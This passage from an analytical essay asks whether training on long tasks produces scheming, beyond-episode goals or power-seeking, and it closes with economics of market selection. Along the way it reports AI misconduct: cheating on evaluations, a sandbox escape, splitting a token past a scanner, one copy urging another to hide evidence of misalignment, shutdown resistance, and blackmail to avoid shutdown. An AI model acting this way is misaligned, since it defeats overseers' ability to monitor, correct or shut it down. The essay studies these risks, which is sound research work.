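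Cheating makes the measurement harder still. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got an estimate of about 11 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, which would help it only on that task.

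### Persistence within a task

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems. Earlier models had given up on this part.

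In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it when the program ran. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access with a monitor that reviews each run as a whole. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

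Both incidents concern the task at hand. The GitHub post had lasting effects: other participants used its method in record-setting entries, and a run of Claude Opus 4.7 credited it. But the model was following the benchmark's instructions, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was trying to help later entrants. An action can have effects long after a task ends even if the system wasn't aiming for them.

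OpenAI shared another set of incidents with METR for the review of GPT-5.6 Sol, and these come closer to showing concern for the future. In some, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Hiding evidence matters only if someone will look for it later, but the model might have done this just to avoid a penalty on its current task, so the incidents don't establish a goal that outlasts the episode.

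*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training on longer runs changes persistence. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate a stronger model's work at a computer's command line. All copies learned from the same 59,407 recorded runs, but the recordings were cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, depending on the copy. Each copy then tried every task in a benchmark eight times.

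| Result | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, all tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Modernizing a Fortran build (out of 8) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Simple web scraper (out of 8) | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Task in the Vim text editor (out of 8) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The Fortran build has to fail before the agent can repair it, so the agent has to continue after an error to succeed. Longer recordings contain more examples of the teacher recovering from errors, and the copy trained on the longest recordings was by far the best at this task.

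Dang and colleagues also report "over-persistence" at 16,000 tokens. On the web scraper, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then broke the script or got stuck in repeated corrections. Successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction at 16,000 tokens, up from 10.8 at 12,000.

The evidence for over-persistence is fairly weak. By the paper's standard, a difference of one or two successes in eight is within the noise, and on the Vim task the copies trained on 8,000 and 16,000 tokens differ by two. On the web scraper, most of the drop had already happened at 12,000 tokens, the length the paper describes as productive, and the result at 16,000 was slightly better. The agents also learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show what training with a reward would select. Even if training on longer runs makes agents slow to stop, an agent that keeps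 correcting a finished script is still working on its current task.

### Long episodes and long-range forecasts

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* considers two ways developers might train a system for long-term tasks. They can use long episodes, or use short episodes and reward behaviour that looks likely to bring about some distant result.

In Carlsmith's example of a long episode, the updates for an action depend on its consequences a month later, so training directly penalizes a system that ignores them. A system that cares only about reward within the episode can then be dangerous in some of the ways a schemer is. For example, it would have reason to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would increase its reward within the month. But training on month-long episodes doesn't directly push the system to care about what happens trillions of years later.

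Training soon becomes impractical as episodes get longer. A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit could let it act for a year and then reward it, but there isn't time to do this repeatedly. Running a thousand copies in parallel would provide more data, but each update would still come a year after the copies started acting. So the company might instead score the AI's short-term behaviour by how likely it seems to increase profit. Carlsmith says that, on one way of using the terms, this is a deliberate attempt at goal misgeneralization, because the company hopes the AI will come to care about a result that the reward doesn't depend on.

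Developers of long-running agents have a similar reason to score intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues report that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers create signals for individual steps. Scoring a step requires judging where it is leading, so training on longer tasks may rely more on forecasts.

The basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals applies to episodes of any length. Training doesn't reward a system for improving what happens after the incentivized episode, and it penalizes the system for giving up reward to do so.

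The strength of the penalty depends on how often the choice comes up. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries in an episode, and a variant of it will give up one delivery whenever this would help after the episode ends. Assume each update multiplies a variant's probability in proportion to its average reward. If the opportunity comes up in every episode, the variant earns 99 instead of 100, and its odds relative to the original halve after 69 updates. If it comes up in one episode in a thousand, the variant averages 99.999, and halving takes about 69,000 updates. If it never comes up, nothing in this calculation removes the goal that extends past the episode. The question is then whether training would produce such a goal in the first place.

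### Goals without an end date

Goals may not come with a time limit, which is one reason to expect some to outlast the episode. A system that learns to solve a mathematics problem within five minutes may still care about the solution after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith also imagines a system that learns to collect gold coins in training. The goal "get gold coins over all time" may work just as well there as "get gold coins in this episode" if the system doesn't know other episodes exist, or if it rarely has to choose between coins now and coins later. Teaching it to stop caring at the episode's end would then take extra work.

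The system may measure time differently from its trainers, counting simulated steps, tokens or clicks. An assistant that has learned to finish within 100 clicks can stay within that limit even if the user leaves for a month halfway through. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because an incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time and the system may have no reason to think in calendar time.

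But many goals need no time limit because they aren't about the future. A system might care that its answer is honest but not care what the answer causes. A robot might aim to put a particular parcel on a particular shelf and have no further aim once the parcel is there. So a goal with no end date leads to concern about the future only if it is about something the system could still affect later.

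If the argument is right, systems may develop goals that outlast the episode whether their training episodes last five minutes or a month, so it also doesn't explain why long tasks would make such goals more likely.

### Habits of looking ahead

Carlsmith's most concrete reason for thinking that episode length matters is that long tasks build habits of thought that a schemer would need. If a network's goals are closely bound up with its ways of thinking, training can't make a schemer just by replacing one goal with another. It also has to build patterns of attention, beliefs and rules of thumb that deal with the future. A system that has practised on month-long tasks already has more of these, because it is more used to reasoning about distant consequences and has better models of them.

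The command-line agents provide some evidence that training on longer runs builds new habits, since the copies that saw more of each run recovered from more errors. The experiment did not test whether such habits extend to events after the task. Longer episodes may also give agents more chances to sacrifice reward for something later, and so give training more chances to penalize that behavior.

Carlsmith also suspects that a system trained to care about the next month or year is more likely than one trained on five-minute tasks to end up optimizing over the indefinite future. He calls this intuition "very hazy" and says he doesn't know how to justify it.

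### Forecasts in place of results

When a grader scores behaviour by the long-run results it expects, a system can earn high reward by sincerely caring about those results, as Carlsmith conceded to Collman. The grader's foresight, rather than the length of the episode, then limits how far into the future training encourages the system to care about results.

Carlsmith points out that companies already train chatbots to be harmless, probably using short conversations, but want them to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody would set it off for ten years. A chatbot's refusals alone don't show whether it cares about the eventual victims or has learned to refuse requests of that kind.

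Forecasts may also be less precise than results. A grader might correctly expect a system's plan to make a company successful in three years but fail to see that it would also harm many other people. If the grader waited three years to give the reward, it could take that harm into account. With only the forecast, it would reward a system that cares only about the company as much as one that also cares about those people. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks forecasts increase the risk of accidentally creating a goal that leads to scheming.

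The system may also learn to satisfy the grader without having the distant result as a goal. The growing preference for the grader in the o3 checkpoints makes this a serious possibility for large training runs. Carlsmith notes that if the grader judges well and is hard to manipulate, a system gains little by thinking about the grader rather than the result, so a system with either motive could do well.

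A system that cares only about its next reward could still help with long projects. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and doesn't know how but can recognize a good next step. An AI that cares only about approval of its latest suggestion would do best by suggesting steps that lead to the money. MONA similarly has the AI propose steps and an overseer judge whether they serve the long-term goal.

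This matters for the third premise of the selection argument because a short-range goal combined with long-range supervision can replace a long-range goal. But if the supervisor is easy to fool, the AI will learn to suggest plans that only look good, and some tasks may be too hard for anyone to check. Developers may also train systems on long-range goals directly if that works better.

### A distant goal as a means to reward

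Training might also favour a distant goal because of how that goal makes the system behave during training. A schemer, for example, has reason to score well, because training could change its goal if it scored badly.

Carlsmith describes a research assistant that has learned to pursue its own curiosity within each episode, which reduces its reward. Training could weaken the curiosity. But it could also make the assistant care about satisfying its curiosity over a longer period, so that it does its work properly now in order to pursue its curiosity after the episode ends.

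But each update makes a small change and follows only immediate improvements in reward. Suppose the assistant cares about satisfying its curiosity only over the next five minutes. Extending that horizon to six minutes won't make it play along if it can't expect to escape further training in that time. Reward may not improve until the horizon is long enough to make playing along worthwhile, in which case nothing would push the horizon to lengthen. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family soon, and says that no tiny change to his brain seems likely to make him devoted to the far future.

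Carlsmith doesn't consider this decisive, because people once had a similar intuition that eyes couldn't evolve. There may also be an easier path, in which a long-range drive arises for some other reason, alongside many other drives, and leads to a little strategic good behaviour. Updates could then strengthen the drive step by step, since each step would raise the reward. But this path requires a long-range drive to exist already.

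A distant goal doesn't have to involve power, either. An AI might do well in training because it wants its developers to get raises and expects good results to help them. Good behaviour also may not protect a goal. *New report*, Carlsmith's summary of his work, points out that training might keep changing a system's goals even while the system earns high reward.

Before the coin collector understands that it is in training, trainers can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalize it for waiting. In the robot example, this would make the trade come up in every episode instead of once in a thousand. Once the system understands training, it might recognize the offer as a test and take the coins now to keep training from changing its goal.

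### Counting goals

Carlsmith also gives a version of the counting argument, in which schemers are likely because so many long-term goals would lead to scheming, but he warns that it can neglect the pressure that training puts on the goals themselves. He guesses that, in training, the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs the advantage of having so many goals to choose among. In 2023 he estimated about a 25% chance that scheming would substantially explain the good performance of a somewhat better than human-level system that developers trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He assumed that the system would have coherent goals and understand its situation.

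In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network learns to answer 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to answer the other 40, and only about one in 11 million gets at least 36 right. If training picked among them at random, a good score on the new questions would be almost impossible. Yet networks often do well on new questions, because training strongly favours some ways of fitting the data over others.

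This is a good reply to any argument that relies on counting alone, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely, because the solutions that training favours could include them. The new questions resemble the training questions and have right answers, whereas a goal about the year 3000 and a goal about today's task can lead to identical behaviour on both sets. Good test scores are therefore evidence that training strongly favours some solutions over others, but weak evidence about which goals it favours.

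### The comparison with human evolution

Some people care about what the world will be like in thousands of years. Natural selection responds only to past results, so nothing that happens then can have led it to favour this concern. Such a process can therefore produce minds with goals about times later than any of the results that shaped them.

The comparison is weaker as a prediction about AI because evolution doesn't reset the world at the end of an episode. An ancestor who ruined the family's land could reduce the number of their descendants for generations, so selection could favour concern for events well after an individual's death. People who care about the distant future may be extending a concern that selection directly favoured. Training a chatbot on separate short conversations doesn't directly favour concern for what happens after each one ends.

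The long-range goals may also depend heavily on reflection. Carlsmith describes evolution as producing a tangle of impulses and desires, which some people later examined and decided were really about the long-term future. Some accounts of AI risk assume that a capable system will do the same with its own impulses. Carlsmith is sceptical, because some people have little interest in such reflection but still do other difficult thinking well. Reflective people also often choose short-term goals.

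A language model may acquire long-range goals more directly than by reflecting on its impulses, because it learns from text written by people who worry about the climate in 2100 or the survival of humanity. If reinforcement learning rarely penalizes these goals, they could persist from pretraining. Long tasks wouldn't then have produced the goals, though training on such tasks could make the model better at pursuing them.

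### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical systems on different horizons and then measured whether they would give anything up for outcomes after the episode. Several have varied the horizon but measured other things, such as skill. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 actions per task. The agent with the 5-action limit learned quickly but then got worse with more training, while the agent with the 20-action limit learned slowly but later became more robust. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that agents that learned by imitation got worse at reaching nearby goals when their training used more distant ones. The effect was milder with reinforcement learning.

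MONA's box-pushing tests came closer to showing whether long tasks produce goals that outlast the episode, because they varied how many steps ahead an agent optimized. But blocking the camera increased the agent's reward within the same episode.

The missing experiment could use a simulated hospital. Researchers would train copies of one base model on episodes of a day, a week and a month, rewarding only the deliveries made before each episode ended. After training, they would offer each copy a trade near the end of an episode. If the copy gives up some deliveries now, the hospital will make ten more after the episode is over. A copy that will give up at most two values a later delivery at about a fifth of a current one. A copy that won't give up any values ten later deliveries less than one current delivery.

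As a control, the researchers would have to give the base model the same test, because it might already value the future. They would also have to check that each copy knows when its episode ends, since a copy that expects credit for the later deliveries would accept the trade without caring about them. Running the simulation at different speeds would show whether the copies track calendar time or their own steps. The experiment would work best with models too weak to recognize the trade as a test.

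Another group of copies could train on one-day episodes in which a grader rewards them for the deliveries it expects over the following month. The researchers could then offer trades that bring benefits after that month, or trades that raise deliveries by causing harm the grader couldn't have foreseen.

If training on longer tasks makes agents care about the future in general, the copies trained on longer episodes should give up more for deliveries that come after their episode ends. If it only makes them care about the future until the end of the longer episode, the copy trained on month-long episodes will sacrifice deliveries early in the month to make more three weeks later, but it won't make the same trade on the last day, when the extra deliveries would come after the episode ends.

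## Whether selection favours acquiring resources

Training on long tasks could favour gathering resources without producing any concern for the distant future, because resources are useful within an episode. For example, a hospital robot can use a spare battery during its shift even if nothing after the shift affects what it does.

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, which is hard to dispute. Bostrom also inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* treats this inference as a separate claim and rejects it. Being a billionaire would help with many of Gallow's aims, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more than the money. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same distinction with a bank robbery.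 The money would be useful, but someone who also cares about other people and the rule of law won't steal it.

For a trained system, the claim holds only if extra resources raise the score on the training tasks and training produces a system that takes them. The best-known theorems instead address how many of an agent's possible goals would favour keeping its options open.

### One cupboard and three rooms

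Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction. The left door leads to a cupboard where it will stay switched off for good. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can enter the pharmacy, the laundry or the kitchen and stay there. It can't go back through any door. We draw the robot's values for the four final places independently from the same continuous distribution, so each place is equally likely to have the highest value. The best place is therefore behind the right door three times in four. If the hall led to 99 rooms, the best place would be behind the right door 99 times in 100.

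Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, for environments with finitely many states where the agent earns a reward for each state it visits. Their results don't require the values to be drawn independently. Any four different values can be assigned to the four places in 24 orders, and the highest value lands on the cupboard in 6 of them and on a room in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues say that a result holds for "most" goals, they mean that it holds for most reorderings of any given goal.

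They also define power. Let V*(s) be the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Let R(s) be the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. Then

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E averages over the goals the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cupboard has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. (That this equals the earlier probability is a coincidence of the even spread.)

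The result about shutdown assumes an agent that always acts to maximise its average reward over an unlimited future. If the discount factor γ were 0, only the next place would count, and the robot would choose between the hall and the cupboard with even odds. The three rooms affect its choice only if it looks beyond the hall, so the result assumes a long horizon, which training may or may not produce.

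It also gives every reordering of a goal the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some goals more likely than others. They conjecture that agents will gather resources, extrapolating from the result about shutdown, but they don't prove it. They also say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

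Thorstad objects that the count is too easy to change. Suppose engineers replace the cupboard with a network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can wander for ever but never leave. If the left door led to seven sleep modes, the best place would be behind it seven times in ten, and by the theorem's reasoning most robots would put themselves to sleep. If that reasoning is right, engineers can easily remove the danger. But a sensible robot might value all seven sleep modes about equally. In that case we can't simply count places, and the argument that most goals oppose shutdown also loses its basis.

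I think this objection defeats the argument from counting doors, but a smaller point is still true. A robot whose goal concerns deliveries values the pharmacy differently from the cupboard because it can deliver things in one and not in the other. This difference comes from the robot's goal, and we can't learn it by counting doors.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability. It considers any procedure that takes in settings, such as a reward function, and leads to an outcome. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to the rooms if, whenever its settings lead to shutdown, rearranging them would lead to a room instead.

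In the robot's case, three rearrangements do this. Each swaps the cupboard's value with that of one room:

| Settings | Cupboard | Pharmacy | Laundry | Kitchen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Shutdown |
| Swap with pharmacy | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Pharmacy |
| Swap with laundry | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Laundry |
| Swap with kitchen | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Kitchen |

Undoing a swap recovers the original setting, so no two originals lead to the same rearranged setting. Each setting that leads to shutdown therefore has three rearranged versions of its own that don't, and at least three quarters of the settings that lead to one or the other avoid shutdown. With n such swaps, the ratio is at least n to 1. The earlier paper guaranteed only that the settings favouring the larger group of outcomes were at least as numerous as the rest.

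Even a crude procedure can be retargetable. One that picks a final place at random ends up in a room three times out of four, and Turner and Tadepalli show that a simple trial-and-error learner can be retargetable too. A procedure that always chooses the cupboard, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a series of deadly rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward couldn't retarget it to anything outside. A better explorer could learn to fetch a key from the first room or a sword from a later one, depending on which earned more reward. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and so will more often produce systems that seek power.

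Whether the procedure favours survival depends largely on what it can be retargeted between. At the start of the game, the player has five possible moves. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. A procedure that can be retargeted between final outcomes will usually choose to climb down, because most outcomes require survival. A procedure that can be retargeted between first moves will usually choose one of the other four, and the player will die.

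This result bears on the third premise of the selection argument, that the process can produce systems with the property. A method that can train a robot to do almost anything can train it to avoid shutdown. Whether it does depends on the reward the trainers choose, and they don't choose it by shuffling values at random.

### When training has already fixed some preferences

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. They call these the training-compatible goal set. In the video game where the coin was always at the end of the level, the set contains both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one goal from the set at random.

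They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to places it never saw in training. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a new place doesn't change how the agent should have behaved in training, so the swapped goal stays in the set. If the agent could keep returning to any of n new places, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. For three rooms, that is again three quarters.

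In their version, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect a room's reward repeatedly. The proof works only if the agent values later rewards enough for the repeated visits to add up to more than one. The robot reaches the cupboard in one step and a room in two, so with a discount factor of γ the visits to a room are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). This is more than 1 when γ is above one half.

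The three quarters depend on training having said nothing about these places. Suppose the trainers often asked the robot to enter the cupboard when it could have gone to the pharmacy instead, and rewarded it for complying, so that it now values the cupboard more. If the other values remain independent draws, the chance that the cupboard is best of all rises from one in four to one in two. Each further room that training ranks below the cupboard adds another quarter:

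| Rooms ranked below the cupboard in training | Chance that the cupboard is best |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| One | 50% |
| Two | 75% |
| All three | 100% |

If training had ranked even one room above the cupboard, the chance would be zero. A modest amount of training on the relevant choice can outweigh the counting argument in either direction.

Training probably also affects behaviour in situations it never tested. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended. They have never been in that situation, but they leave the snake alone because they have learned not to steal. Language models similarly learn what theft is and decline new invitations to steal. Thorstad concludes that treating all goals compatible with training as equally likely is implausible.

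Generalization can work against people who want an off-switch as well as help them. If a robot's trainers have always rewarded finished rounds and never rewarded stopping early, the robot may carry the habit of finishing into a new building. Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, and that every goal consistent with its training is equally likely.

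### Gallow's objection and a reply

Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption that a superintelligence would be ideally rational, with desires sampled at random from all possible desires. Unlike in Turner and colleagues' work, these desires can concern the agent's own actions as well as the states it ends up in. An agent that most wants to calculate digits of π might not want to pause to seize more computers.

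With desires like these, Gallow proves that in any single decision the agent is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. This holds whatever the acts are, so "take the resources" has no advantage over "leave them". When the decision has several stages, a bias does appear towards choices that allow more choices later, and the robot at the junction would therefore lean towards the hall. Gallow finds two other biases, towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. (Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the last of these, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

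A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. With up to ten rounds there are eleven possible plans, and only one takes the safe option straight away, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan has a 10 in 11 chance of pulling the trigger at least once.

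Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask someone for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

The main reply, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defends part of the original claim. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even take a small risk to get it.

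Real options are rarely so nested, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what an agent with random goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can pull one of two levers. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first lever and 5/6 from the second. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 and 1/2, so which lever gives more power depends on the agent.

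Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is much stronger for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal. It is not very informative about agents among powerful rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that power-seeking comes in degrees, since a state can seek power without destroying its competitors.

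The two philosophers differ partly because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. Tarsney allows that an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power, but supposes that, if we know nothing about its goals, such a dislike is no more probable than a liking. That is reasonable for an unknown mind, but a trained system's attitude needs to be investigated, because its trainers may have rewarded or penalized taking resources thousands of times.

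### When taking more raises the reward

Suppose that fetching a spare battery takes the robot as long as two deliveries, and that the battery then allows one extra delivery every day, including the first. Fetching it means the robot makes one fewer delivery in a one-day episode, one more in a three-day episode and 28 more in a thirty-day episode. Training on the longer episodes would favour fetching the battery even if the robot cared about nothing after the episode ended.

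Acquiring more resources helps an agent only if it is short of them. If a hospital's wards order ten parcels a day and its delivery robot can already deliver ten, a second battery adds no deliveries. Tasks with a fixed end point, such as repairing a program until its tests pass, reward extra resources only until the agent has enough to finish, whereas a score that keeps rising with output rewards them for as long as they increase output.

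Trainers can also penalize taking resources. Suppose that occupying the shared charger earns the robot three more points, and that a supervisor who notices deducts 20. Occupying the charger then raises the robot's expected score whenever the supervisor notices less than 15% of the time. If the supervisor watches only the ground floor, the highest-scoring policy is to share the charger there and occupy the ones upstairs, and training could favour this policy if the robot can tell the floors apart. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a more worrying version, in which a system with broad, misaligned goals behaves well only while it expects supervisors to penalize it for misbehaving.

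Training can reward staying in operation in the same way. Thorstad discusses small grid worlds in which an agent collects coins until the run ends, and can press a button to make the run longer. In one example, a run lasts two steps and the button adds three. Standard agents often learn to press it because the extra steps let them collect both coins. They don't need a drive to survive to learn this, since the updates reinforce whatever behaviour earns more coins.

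Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in such worlds with a reward designed to make them indifferent to how long the run lasts. They measured this by the entropy of the run lengths,

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that presses the button half the time scores 1, the maximum, and one that presses it 90% of the time scores 0.47. The agents learned to be almost neutral about the length, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they got.

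Thorstad points out that a neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins lie beyond it, so its total can fall arbitrarily far behind that of an ordinary agent. The experiment is good evidence that trainers can remove the tendency in simple settings, but people who judge systems by total output might not want to because of this shortfall.

### Tests of shutdown

In the best-known shutdown test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen language models mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. As Thorstad recounts, a model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

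Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate at which they resisted it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the model was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

The dispute is about whether the models were protecting themselves or just trying to finish. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, clarified the stronger instruction by telling three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems. The resistance disappeared, and it also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this, so the result favours the reading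 that the models were following an instruction to complete the problems and weren't sure which instruction took priority.

Thorstad adds that this was a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the trouble came from one model. These points fairly limit what the test shows about catastrophes. But saying that the model was only trying to finish its task does little to rebut Omohundro, whose chess robot also resists being switched off only because it has more chess to play. The more telling difference is that a clear instruction usually removed the behaviour, whereas the chess robot's goal gives it no reason to obey one.

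Another test did involve something like taking a resource. Anthropic gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails that implied a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had asked it to gather leverage, but the emails supplied that leverage, so the test is weak evidence about what a model would seek out on its own.

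A closer test would place a useful resource, such as extra computing power, within a model's reach without permitting the model to use it. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning would then show whether training had made it more inclined to take the resource.

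## What economics shows about market selection for rationality

Market competition, like training, could favour agents that accumulate resources. Firms that make money can expand, and investors who bet well have more to bet with next time. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether this leaves only rational agents, and people who make predictions about competition among AI products often borrow their reasoning.

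### The as-if argument

Textbook economics assumes that firms maximize profit. Critics said that managers lack both the information and the tools for the necessary calculations. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that success depends on results, whatever the motives. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the travellers planned their route.

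An industry can change in the same way without any of its firms changing. Suppose wages rise, and every bakery owner tells an interviewer that they have kept the same staff. Bakeries that already employed fewer people per oven now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average bakery ends up with fewer workers.

Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a firm may have lasted a century by chance.

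Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that a business will prosper and expand when its behaviour happens to be consistent with rational maximization of returns, and will otherwise tend to lose resources (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2008, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*). On this view, economists may treat firms *as if* they maximized profit.

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that Alchian's version is much milder. Alchian said only that firms with positive profits survive, and a firm can make a profit by being better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Competition therefore can't select a firm that maximizes profit if no firm in the market does.

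### Winter's objections

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that selection needs behaviour to persist. Friedman had allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from anything, even chance. Suppose each bakery owner tosses a coin every year to choose between two equally good flours, and the bakeries that buy the cheaper one grow by 10% while the others stay the same size. The bakeries that chose the cheaper flour grow from 50% of the industry to 52.4%, but the next year the owners toss again, and the share using it returns to about 50%. In the Price equation, the transmission term cancels the selection term. If each bakery instead kept its first choice as a fixed routine, the share would pass 90% within 24 years.

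Firms with better routines must also be able to enter the industry and grow. If a city gives licences only to its existing bakeries, and none of them uses the best method, competition among them will not spread it. The method also won't spread if the owner of a bakery that uses it spends the profits on herself instead of opening a second shop.

Finally, only relative performance counts, and the growth of successful firms can change which firms do best. Rye bakeries may be the most profitable while they are few, but as they expand, the price of rye bread falls and wheat bakeries may overtake them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports that Richard Nelson and Winter derived Friedman's conclusion in a model with fixed prices. When Blume and Easley let prices respond to firms' growth, only profit maximizers could remain once the economy settled down. But the economy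 didn't have to settle down, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones.

*Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) turned the argument into an explicit model. Satisficing means settling for a result that is good enough. The innovating remnant is the firms that keep trying new methods even when they are doing well enough. Without them, an industry in which every firm breaks even could keep using a mediocre method indefinitely.

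### Profit maximizers that go bankrupt

Even a firm that maximizes profit perfectly may eventually fail. In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms whose owners maximize expected total dividends, with later dividends counting for less. These owners withdraw any reserves above some limit, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt the firm.

Suppose a bakery has an 80% chance each year of gaining $1 million and a 20% chance of losing $1 million, and its owners take out any money above $3 million. Three bad years in a row will bankrupt it. The chance of that in any given three years is 1 in 125, but it is certain to happen eventually. A bakery that starts with $3 million and never pays a dividend has a 63 in 64 chance of surviving forever, though its owners get nothing. Dutta and Radner concluded that if new firms are varied enough, practically all the firms that remain after a long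 time will not have been maximizing profits.

Among real firms, selection can also favour the less efficient. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, questions the habit of inferring efficiency from survival. It cites a study of Japanese firms between 1994 and 1998, in which Kiyohiko Nishimura and colleagues found that productive firms went out of business during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997 while less productive ones survived. Friedman's argument does allow outside money to keep a losing firm alive, and banks may have supplied it here. The post also suggests that imitators may remove the advantage of efficient pioneers, which then fail.

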